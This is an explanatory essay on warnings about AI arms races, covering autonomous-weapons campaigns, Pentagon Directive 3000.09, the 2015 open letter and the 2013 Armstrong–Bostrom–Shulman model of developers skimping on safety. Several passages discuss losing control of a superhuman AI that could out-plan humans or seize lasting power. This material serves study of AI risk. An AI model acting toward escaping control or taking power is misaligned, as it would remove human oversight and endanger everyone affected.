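# Warnings about an AI arms race, from the 2010s to 2026

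## What an AI arms race is, and what was said before 2012

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology. The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) described the key question for humanity as "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting". It was referring to a race in autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention.

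Some people instead use "AI arms race" to mean a race between states for leadership in AI as a whole, including its civilian uses. Others mean a race to build the first AI that surpasses human beings. A minister who says the country must win the AI race may not disagree with a campaigner who says nobody should start one, because they may be talking about different races.

### Three contests under one name

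The race for AI weapons is between armed forces and the firms that supply them. Each side wants weapons that find and hit targets faster than the enemy's, or that it can field in larger numbers than its soldiers could operate. The 2015 signatories worried most that autonomous weapons would spread. Because these weapons need no rare raw material, the signatories expected major powers to mass-produce them cheaply and terrorists and dictators to get them on the black market. Others worry more that nobody will be held responsible for deaths, or that governments will go to war more readily because they risk fewer of their own people.

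In the race for national leadership, governments compete together with their companies, universities and chip makers for economic growth, military strength and a say in the standards that everybody else has to follow. Much of this would be worth having even without a rival, and two countries can both gain from better medical software, although they can't both have the stronger army. That is one reason many scholars dislike the word "arms" here. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to prefer "technology race", while accepting that such a race can contain an arms race in military AI. The feared harm is that rivalry worsens relations between the states involved and leads governments to approve systems without the checks they would otherwise have made.

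The race to build the first superhuman AI is mostly between a few companies, with states backing them or, in some forecasts, taking their place. Being first matters because a lead of a few months might become permanent if an AI could out-plan every human rival or speed up its own improvement. One fear is that the leading teams will skimp on safety to stay ahead and lose control of what they build, in which case it hardly matters who was in front. Another is that one company or government will win and hold power over everyone else. These fears conflict, because a person who mainly fears a foreign winner has a reason to want their own side to go faster, which makes the loss of control more likely.

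The contests also differ in whether they can end. A weapons race has no finish line, because each side measures itself against the other and may have to build something better next year than it did this year. People who talk about a race to superhuman AI usually imagine a finish line, and much of their alarm comes from that. The contest for leadership in AI is somewhere between the two, since a country can lead for a decade and then fall behind, as countries have done in shipbuilding.

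### Arms races and the security dilemma

Political scientists use "arms race" for a competition in which two or more states build up weapons in response to each other. The term does not cover two countries that enlarge their armies for unrelated reasons. Britain and Germany were in an arms race in the years before 1914, when each planned its battleships based on the other's.

States that want only safety can still end up in such a race because of the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose that two neighbours, A and B, each own 100 armed drones and that neither wants a war. A grows nervous about raids and buys 50 more to guard its border. B doesn't know that they are for defence, only that it now faces 150 drones that could be used to attack it, so it buys 80. A now has 150 drones against B's 180 and concludes that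 it was right to be nervous. Both have spent a good deal of money, and neither is safer than when each had 100. Quite possibly both are less safe, since a more crowded border offers more chances for a mistake.

How badly this goes depends partly on whether attack beats defence. If the side that strikes first is likely to win, B can't safely wait to see what A intends. It also depends on whether B can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If A had bought concrete bunkers, B would have had no reason to respond. AI weapons look hard to tell apart in this way, because whether a drone waits for a person's command or picks its own targets may depend entirely on its software, which a neighbour can't see from across the border.

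Aggression can also cause an arms race. If A really does plan to take B's territory, then B's 80 drones are a sensible precaution, and an agreement to stop buying would mostly help A. But B has to decide without knowing whether A is aggressive or afraid, and states make mistakes in both directions. In the late 1950s American politicians demanded more missiles to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but it later emerged that the United States had been ahead.

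Scholars still disagree about whether arms races cause wars. One argument that they do is that a race feeds suspicion, and a state that is temporarily ahead may be tempted to fight before its rival catches up. The Anglo-German naval race ended with the First World War. But the American-Soviet nuclear race ended without a war between the two countries, and the victors of the First World War stopped a new naval race for a time with the Washington Naval Treaty. States also buy weapons when they expect a war, so races would precede wars even if they did nothing to cause them. A state that stays out of a race to avoid war may also invite an attack.

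The political scientist Charles Glaser takes a position between the camps. He argues that many past races wasted resources and made war more likely, so the states in them would have done better to hold back. But he thinks a state that only wants security can be right to build up when attack has the advantage over defence, when it is declining and faces a rising state, or when new technology makes its existing weapons obsolete. Enthusiasts for military AI say that AI does make existing weapons obsolete, so anyone who warns that a race in AI weapons would end in war also has to explain how these weapons affect the balance between attack and defence, or the time that people have to think.

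The theory needs changes before it applies to the other two contests. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma with the economics of patent races, in which nobody knows how far off the invention is and the first to reach it takes most of the reward. The model has two results that don't follow from the drone example. Competition is especially dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, and spending on safety can raise the total risk because a team that feels safer deploys a less mature system sooner.

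### Forerunners, from the 1980s to 2010

Governments were describing AI as a race to justify spending on it more than thirty years before the 2015 letter. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year state programme to build computers that could reason. The following year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started its Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included a self-driving vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. American supporters of the spending pointed to Japan. The race was for national leadership, though it included a weapons programme. Neither country got the thinking machines it had paid for, and by the early 1990s the money had moved elsewhere.

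Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, gave weapons a prominent place in his book *March of the Machines* (1997). Most of the book argues that machines will become more intelligent than people and then take over. Warwick also made a smaller argument that has held up better, which is that arms races would put constant, hard-to-resist pressure on armies to give their robots more autonomy. This could happen even without superhuman machines, as long as two armies were competing and a human operator slowed one of them down. Reviewers were critical of the rest of the book. In the *New Statesman*, John Durant objected that computers express human power rather than threaten it, and he pointed out Warwick's claim that the chess computer Deep Blue had deliberately let Garry Kasparov win.

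Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached far more readers with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a long essay published in Wired in 2000. The essay was about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy thought these differed from nuclear weapons because their products might copy themselves and knowledge alone might be enough to build them, without rare materials or large plants. He could "easily imagine an arms race" over the three, and thought this was perhaps the greatest risk, since such a race is very hard to stop once it has begun. He also noted that companies were developing these technologies for profit and under competitive pressure, with no enemy in sight, whereas governments had built the bomb in secret laboratories during a war. Of the forerunners described here, Joy comes closest to the later idea of a race between developers.

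Joy considered defensive shields and rejected them as either unworkable or as dangerous as the things they would stop. The remaining option, he thought, was relinquishment, by which he meant that people should agree not to develop technologies that are too dangerous and should limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the 1972 convention banned them. He knew that checking compliance would be the hard part. He wrote that it gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work, and that commercial technologies mix the two thoroughly. He wanted inspection on an unprecedented scale and a code of ethics for scientists and engineers, who would need the courage to blow the whistle.

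The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The 1972 convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, raised a different objection. Kurzweil (2000) replied that the technologies were coming regardless, so the sensible course was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. People later had the same argument about AI alone, over whether anyone can stop a technology that so many want or can only steer it.

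American forces invaded Iraq in 2003 with no robots on the ground, according to *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings. They had 150 at the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. Soldiers steered most of these machines by remote control, but the United States was also developing more autonomous weapons. One munition, LOCAAS, was meant to search an area of 33 square miles by itself, recognise its target and choose between three warhead settings. The philosopher Robert Sparrow used it as an example in *Killer robots*, a 2007 paper on who would be to blame when such a weapon killed the wrong people. He argued that the programmer can't foresee what an autonomous system will do, the officer who launches it doesn't pick the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He concluded that it would be unethical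 to use such weapons.

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, wrote in the *Guardian* in August 2007 that robot wars were already a reality. In February 2008 he warned the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, that the world was seeing the first steps towards an international robot arms race. He said that many countries had joined in, and that the United States was well ahead and planned to spend about $4 billion on unmanned systems by 2010. He added that terrorists might soon find robots a useful replacement for suicide bombers.

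Sharkey and Sparrow then met the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro in Sheffield in September 2009 (one of the four joined remotely) and founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recalled in *Armed military robots* that the group was founded because autonomous weapons had appeared in the plans of every American military service since the early 2000s, but no states were discussing the consequences with each other. Sharkey told *New Scientist* that the world seemed to be "rushing headlong" into such weapons (reproduced in ICRAC, 2009).

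ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) calls on the international community to begin discussing arms control. It proposes that the discussion include a ban on armed autonomous systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". It also lists limits on the range and armament of remotely controlled robots, and bans on robots with nuclear weapons and on robot weapons in space. The majority at a workshop in Berlin the following year went further and demanded an arms control regime, which would also cap the number and endurance of remotely controlled systems.

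The Berlin text also addresses the argument that drives a race. Military planners could say that robots will have to decide for themselves because the enemy's robots will, and a machine that waits for a human loses. The signatories told the world to reject this argument. They wrote that it would be all the better if the rule made armed robots less effective against each other. That answer works if everybody keeps the rule, but it offers very little to a state that suspects its neighbour of cheating. The text calls the measure verifiable without explaining how anyone would verify it. In the journal issue that Altmann and colleagues edited in 2013, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, two of the 21 signatories, stressed how hard it would be to define autonomy and to check what a robot can do. They suggested that the American president start by declaring limits for the United States alone.

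### What was missing

Understandably, these warnings did not move governments much. Joy worried about intelligent robots by 2030, but he also wrote that in his own work on software the ability of machines to think had always been "so clearly absent" that it seemed very far off. The publicity for Warwick's book had promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years, but none appeared. Sharkey, by contrast, feared robots too crude to tell whom they should shoot. He said in Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) that the military had "a strange view of AI".

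Armies bought robots in these years and included autonomy in their plans. They had also long owned some weapons that fire automatically, such as the guns that protect ships from incoming missiles, and the Berlin signatories were willing to consider exceptions for customary automation of this kind. Those guns need very little AI because they shoot at anything fast and close. It takes a great deal of AI to tell combatants from civilians, and before 2012 no program could do it reliably enough for a general to depend on it in battle or for a president to call it the key to national power. In 2012, neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, began to recognise objects in photographs far better than earlier software had.

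## 2012–2017: the campaign against autonomous weapons and its open letters

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report in which they asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons, which nobody had built yet. Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that sometimes stop a soldier from killing civilians. It also argued that holding anyone accountable for the weapons' actions would be so hard that the law would lose some of its power to deter, a worry that Robert Sparrow had raised five years earlier. Neither argument depends on an arms race, since an army with no rivals could cause both harms. There also seemed to be time, since experts cited in the report predicted that such weapons were 20 to 30 years away.

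### The Pentagon's rules

Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), it was the first policy that any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The definition it gives of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists (2012) reproduced, is close to the campaigners' own, but specifies that somebody has activated the weapon first. The directive's main rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department did not say how much judgment is appropriate.

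The directive requires more approvals for some weapons than for others. Weapons that attack only targets a person has picked go through the Pentagon's ordinary purchasing process, as do weapons that disrupt equipment by means such as jamming. So do supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack, provided they don't select humans as targets. Any other autonomous weapon needs approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer, once before formal development and again before troops receive it. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive these requirements, except for the legal review.

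The clause about humans only rules out the faster approval route. A military service that wanted a robot to target people could still apply to the three senior officials, and the text would not require them to refuse if the robot passed its tests and legal review.

Early readers disagreed about what the United States had promised. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, read the directive as a general five-to-ten-year ban on using the weapons, with some loopholes. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the robot arms control committee ICRAC, thought it looked like a "stony rejection" of the call for a ban, because it presumed that the United States would go ahead with the weapons. Gubrud's reading fits the text better, because although the directive had an expiry date, it also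 instructed commanders to use autonomous weapons in accordance with the rules.

Pentagon officials more or less confirmed this when they revised the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon and that the revision was "not a major policy change" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2023). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the phrase about human judgment and adds the department's ethical principles for AI, a working group and a flow chart for deciding which weapons need senior review. It also opens the quick route to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the clearer procedure was meant to encourage project managers to go ahead. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained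 that the department had missed a chance to clear up the old ambiguities.

They were still there in 2026, when President Trump ordered another update by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wrote that there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

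### The campaign reaches the United Nations

A coalition of non-governmental organisations, coordinated by Human Rights Watch, launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. It wanted a treaty that would ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. The following month Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, asked countries to declare national moratoria on such weapons. In November, seven months after the campaign's launch, the 117 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. The states had only agreed to talk, and because the CCW decides by consensus, any one of them could later block a treaty.

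Some people thought the race had already begun. In November 2014 Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher, told the *New York Times* that an autonomous weapons arms race was already taking place. A commentator in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, called the UN report a valiant effort but saw signs of a race in many places, including Britain's Taranis, a combat aircraft with much more autonomy than the drones then in service. If they were right, a ban would have to stop a race rather than prevent one, which is harder because states would have to give up weapons or programmes they had already paid for.

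### Who signed the 2015 letter

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, had the idea for the open letter of 28 July 2015. He had spoken to the CCW states that April. In a radio interview on GBH (2015), he described sentry robots in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas that could track a person from two miles away and kill them with a rifle. He said a human had to approve each shot unless somebody switched the robot to automatic.

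Organisers announced the letter at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires with about 1,500 signatures. A week later it had more than 17,000, according to *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015), a pro-campaign essay in Scientific American. The campaign's copy of the letter (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 others, an undated total of 20,171. By 15 January 2016 the number of researchers had reached 3,037, and in May 2026 the institute's web page showed 34,378 signatures in all.

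About one signatory in seven worked in the field. Reporters mostly wrote about Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, none of whom was an AI researcher. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) lists more than 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations, along with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 21 of his staff. The letter did not bind them or their employers to anything, including limits on later military work. Russell told Communications of the ACM (2015) that a person could consistently argue for a ban while working on AI weapons, for example to defend their country against an attack by a larger enemy that had them.

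### What the signatories claimed

The signatories' definition of autonomous weapons covers a quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. It excludes cruise missiles, as well as remotely piloted drones when humans make all the targeting decisions. The ban they asked for was narrower, covering only "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They did not define "offensive" or "meaningful".

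Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who helped to organise the letter, said that the vagueness was deliberate, because diplomats would bargain over the wording at the last minute anyway and a precise definition would leave them less room. He admitted that "fire and forget" missiles already sound a lot like autonomous weapons. The word "offensive" was useful because navies would not give up the guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* also treats the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome as precursors that are not the main subject of the debate. But in a security dilemma, states cannot reliably tell offence from defence. Russell used the Korean sentries as his example of what was repulsive about such weapons, yet a government could call them defensive because they guard a border. A ban on machines that select people as targets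 would have covered the sentries but not the anti-missile guns.

The letter's signatories wrote that technology would allow armies to deploy autonomous weapons within "years, not decades", a much shorter forecast than that of *Losing Humanity* less than three years earlier. One of the letter's drafters said in Defense One (2015) that a hobbyist could already fit a quadcopter with sensors, software and a gun, though the result would be crude and of little use against serious weaponry. The drafter compared it to DARPA's slow, clumsy self-driving vehicle of the 1980s, which bore little resemblance to the Google and Tesla cars of 2015.

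The forecast of an arms race is hard to reconcile with another argument for a ban, that AI can't tell civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack is proportionate, unless some buyers don't need the weapon to discriminate well. The signatories wrote about such buyers, including dictators who want to control their populations and warlords who want to kill one ethnic group. A machine that makes many mistakes is good enough for them, whereas an army that obeys the law of war would have to wait for a better one.

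The signatories wrote that "if any major military power pushes ahead", a global arms race is "virtually inevitable", but they did not explain why. The *Scientific American* essay gives the usual explanation that states in a race pursue their own short-term interests at the expense of everybody's long-term interests, including their own. That explains how a race continues. To prove that one country's programme would set off a global race, the signatories would also have had to show that other countries could not respond in some other way, such as buying defences or agreeing on limits after seeing the first weapons.

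The claim is also hard to test, because nobody specified what would count as "pushing ahead". At the end of 2015 the Pentagon asked for $12–15 billion for AI and autonomous weaponry in its 2017 budget. The deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, wanted competitors "to wonder what's behind the black curtain", as the Future of Life Institute (2017) noted in an article about fears that a race had already begun. He said the aim was to keep a military edge over China and Russia. The signatories could reasonably have seen this as a push, which by their own reasoning made their letter too late within months, or as only research, with the 2012 directive still in force and time left to act.

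### Kalashnikovs and chemists

In 2015, the signatories compared autonomous weapons mainly to the Kalashnikov, the cheap and sturdy Soviet rifle that factories in many countries have made by the tens of millions. They also described autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms.

The signatories expected autonomous weapons to spread as Kalashnikovs had, from the major powers' factories to the black market. One Kalashnikov is not very dangerous by the standards of modern war. The harm comes from how many there are and who ends up holding them, often decades after a government ordered them. A nuclear weapon is terrible even if only one exists, but building it takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make and inspectors can look for. Terrorists would not obey a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they would have far fewer to buy if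 it kept the major powers from setting up production lines.

Not all the signatories believed in this danger. Gubrud, who signed, told *Communications of the ACM* that people had to get away from "James Bond cartoon fantasies" about small actors with superweapons. He thought autonomy would make an army somewhat stronger but would not let North Korea defeat the United States. He feared stockpiles held by the great powers and a new Cold War between them. But he was talking about conquest, and a warlord who wants to clear a province does not need to defeat the United States. Both dangers could be real, but they call for somewhat different treaties. A treaty on great-power stockpiles could work with a few members who watch each other closely, while a treaty on the black market needs every country with a capable drone industry to join.

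The signatories also had a professional reason to object. They compared themselves to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons and supported the treaties against them. They worried that if a minority of their colleagues built autonomous weapons, the public would turn against AI in general and lose its benefits. Campaigners rarely admit this kind of self-interest, and doing so probably made the signatories more convincing, since they were asking governments to forbid something that some of them could have been paid to make. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that the people building the technology were telling the world they wanted nothing to do with such weapons.

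The comparison is historically too kind to chemists. Fritz Haber, who later won a Nobel Prize, directed Germany's first large gas attack in 1915, and the treaty that bans chemical weapons outright was not agreed until the 1990s. The signatories wrote that such agreements had "successfully prohibited" these weapons, less than two years after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It would be fairer to say that the treaties made the weapons rare and disgraceful, a result the campaign would have been very happy to achieve for autonomous weapons.

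### Objections and replies

A common objection was that nobody could enforce a ban. Evan Ackerman, who writes about robots for *IEEE Spectrum*, argued within days of the letter that no treaty would keep people from building armed robots, because building them was too easy when anybody could buy a quadcopter in a toy shop. The Week's *Why it's too late to prevent the robot apocalypse* (2015) was gloomier, arguing that humanity had sealed its fate with robotics long ago.

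Walsh's favourite reply was to cite the ban on blinding lasers, which the CCW states agreed in 1995. Lasers are common and some can blind people, but he pointed out that no arms company sells them for that purpose. A treaty can work without stopping every amateur from building the weapon, if it ends legal sales and makes the weapon shameful to own.

The ban on blinding lasers was a weaker precedent than Walsh needed. Armies lost little by giving them up, because they had other ways to disable an enemy and could keep lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs. Autonomy might decide battles, which gives states a reason to cheat on a ban. It is also much easier to hide than a laser, since it may be only software. Nobody involved with the letter explained how a government would check its rivals' code.

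Other critics thought that a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had argued for years that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't act out of panic or revenge, and it can hold its fire when the situation is unclear, since losing a machine is better than killing a child. Arkin did not claim that any robot could do this yet, and he favoured a moratorium until they could. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, saw no immediate crisis for the laws of war. Its *Autonomous Military Technology* argues that truly autonomous systems will not arrive suddenly and that lawmakers should set guidelines for their development.

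The signatories answered that AI can protect civilians without deciding whom to kill. Walsh gave the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. He said better software could have identified the aircraft and left the decision to fire with a human. This answers much of Arkin's case, but leaving the decision to a human won't work when an attack comes too fast for anyone to decide or when the enemy jams the radio link.

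The disagreement is partly about what to compare. Arkin compared a future robot with a frightened soldier in the same situation, and the robot may well do better. The signatories compared a world full of such robots with a world that had banned them. They also worried that leaders would go to war more readily. A weapon that kills fewer civilians in each battle can still kill more overall if there are more battles, or if the next owner removes the restraints. Nobody in 2015 had data on either point.

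Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, agreed with the campaigners that military competition in AI was dangerous. But he argued that the race was already well under way, because AI research had been tied to defence for much of its history. That tie also weakens the comparison with chemists. Chemistry was an established science with many civilian uses before armies used gas, whereas the American military had funded much AI research since the field's early days, including the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s.

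Geist also thought the campaign was too narrow, since some of the riskiest military uses of AI don't involve selecting and engaging targets. For example, a ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover software that finds an enemy's hidden missile launchers, because the software only locates them and a general decides what to do next. But a country whose launchers are no longer hidden may fear losing them in a first strike.

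Geist concluded that people would have to manage the race. According to a summary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Emerging tech in 2016*, he wanted AI researchers to develop a responsible security culture, and "Track II" diplomacy, in which scholars and former officials from rival countries talk unofficially, to prepare the ground for later arms control. These proposals are more realistic than a ban if great powers won't sign one, but they require very little of those powers. A government could welcome both and still buy whatever weapons it liked. A treaty on machines that kill people doesn't really conflict with informal talks about everything else, so Geist's argument is a better reason to add to the campaign's proposals than to drop the ban.

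### Company founders and a film

In August 2017 the Future of Life Institute published a second letter, addressed to the CCW and signed by 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries, including Musk and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. The founders wrote that they felt especially responsible because others might turn their companies' technology into weapons. They asked states to prevent an arms race, and warned that autonomous weapons would make wars larger and too fast for humans to comprehend, and that hackers might take over the weapons. They implored the states to "find a way to protect us all" but didn't call for a ban, though many newspapers reported that they did. Perhaps they thought a softer request would get more signatures or offend fewer governments. The CCW's new group of governmental experts was due to meet for the first time on the day the letter came out,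 but it postponed the meeting because some states hadn't paid their contributions.

When the group did meet, from 13 to 17 November 2017, the campaign had a film to show: *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute drama that Russell made with the Future of Life Institute. It opens with a salesman on stage presenting a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and sets off a small explosive charge. Fictional news reports then show swarms of these drones killing politicians in the US Capitol and, later, students who had shared a political video. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the component technologies already exist. In *The serious stuff*, a blog post from that week, the biologist Matthew Cobb (2017) told his readers to watch the film "and be chilled", and noted that the campaign expected more than 70 states to attend the meeting in Geneva.

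*Slaughterbots* showed what living with cheap weapons that pick out individuals might be like, which the open letters could not do. It also invited the complaint that campaigners were exploiting science fiction. An earlier article in The Conversation, *The autonomous killing systems of the future are already here*, shared the 2015 signatories' concerns but warned against reducing them to images from the *Terminator* films. That criticism mostly does not apply to the film, which has no conscious machines and whose villains are people.

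Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that December that governments were unlikely to mass-produce tiny drones for killing crowds, that people would develop defences against them, and that states keep most of their advanced weapons away from terrorists. Few terrorists do own guided missiles, but those are expensive and armies count each one. If the signatories were right about the price of the drones, armies would issue them by the crate and would probably lose track of more of them, as they have with rifles.

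## 2013–2018: warnings about a race to build the first superhuman AI

In October 2013, while campaigners were lobbying governments about killer robots, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published an eight-page mathematical model of a race to build the first true AI. The institute, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied threats to humanity's survival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the AI, which is assumed to be extremely powerful. No team is building a weapon or wants to hurt anyone, but a team can finish sooner by skimping on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used the model to study how often the race would end in disaster as a result.

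### The 2013 model, step by step

In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and its score is c − s. A completely safe team with a capability of 1.5 therefore scores 0.5 and loses to a team with a capability of 0.8 that takes no precautions. The team with the highest score switches on its AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

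Dropping every precaution gains a team at most one point, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. When μ is 10, the most capable team usually wins however much risk the others take, but when μ is 0.1, the outcome depends mostly on how much risk each team takes.

A team gets 1 for building an AI that works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

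They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard it was to build AI. Since all the teams are equally ignorant, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

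Suppose that one team now lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score goes up by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team on average and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win gains it the difference, which is se. Its expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ. The cost is a slightly more dangerous AI in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε × 1/n. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

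se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

This holds when μ is below en, and the probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ is en or more, the teams take full precautions and the probability is 0.

With private information, each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. A team with capability c chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1, so strong teams are careful and weak teams gamble. The most capable team still wins. Averaging its risk over all the capabilities it might have gives the probability of disaster:

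- 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ is below en − e + 1
- (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] if μ is en − e + 1 or more

With public information, every team knows every capability, and the result depends on how far the leader is ahead of the runner-up. Call that lead Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then gets about s − Δ on average, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking pays whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader can't afford to be any safer than that. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader takes 0.3 of the possible precautions and causes a disaster 70% of the time. Averaging over all possible leads gives:

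- 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ is below e
- the same expression plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] if μ is e or more

Take an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2. If two teams know nothing, en is also 2, so both take full precautions and the risk is 0. If there are five teams, each chooses s = 2/5, and the risk is 60%. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
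|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, e = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Nobody has measured μ or e for real developers, so these percentages are not forecasts. They are useful only for comparison with each other.

### What makes the race more dangerous

Enmity between teams raises the risk or leaves it unchanged in every version of the model. Halving the enmity cuts the risk for two teams with private information from 33% to 19%, because a team that is less opposed to a rival's success has less reason to take risks to win. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims.

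More rivals usually raise the risk too, except in a race with private information where capability matters a great deal. If μ is 10 and enmity is 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams but 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take big risks in such a race, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker, which is less likely with four others than with one.

Their most surprising finding was that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know nothing are never worse off than teams that know their own capability, and are often much better off. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that learns another team is close behind has a reason to drop its precautions. But if enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the risk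 is 56% with private information and 42% with public information.

This is hard to turn into advice. Teams that share their work probably trust each other more, which lowers enmity, but they also learn how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues recommended sharing in some situations and secrecy in others, and admitted in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust. They also proposed steering research towards approaches in which recklessness gains a team very little, though they thought this depends mostly on the technology.

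### What later models changed

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Real research depends more on luck, and a weaker laboratory sometimes has the right idea first. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager rebuilt the model for two states and added luck. They called how reliably the better performer wins "decisiveness". When decisiveness is zero, both states are equally likely to win, and as it grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

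In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, enmity still lowers safety, and complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information. But public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In less decisive races, public information is safer because states may see that their capabilities are far apart and compete less. In the example they plotted, public information becomes the riskier of the two above a decisiveness of 6, and nobody knows how to measure decisiveness for AI.

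They suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily. If AI follows the same pattern, developers could safely share their progress early on but would have more reason to worry about sharing it near the end of development. However, they chose this case to illustrate their model, so it is not a test of the model.

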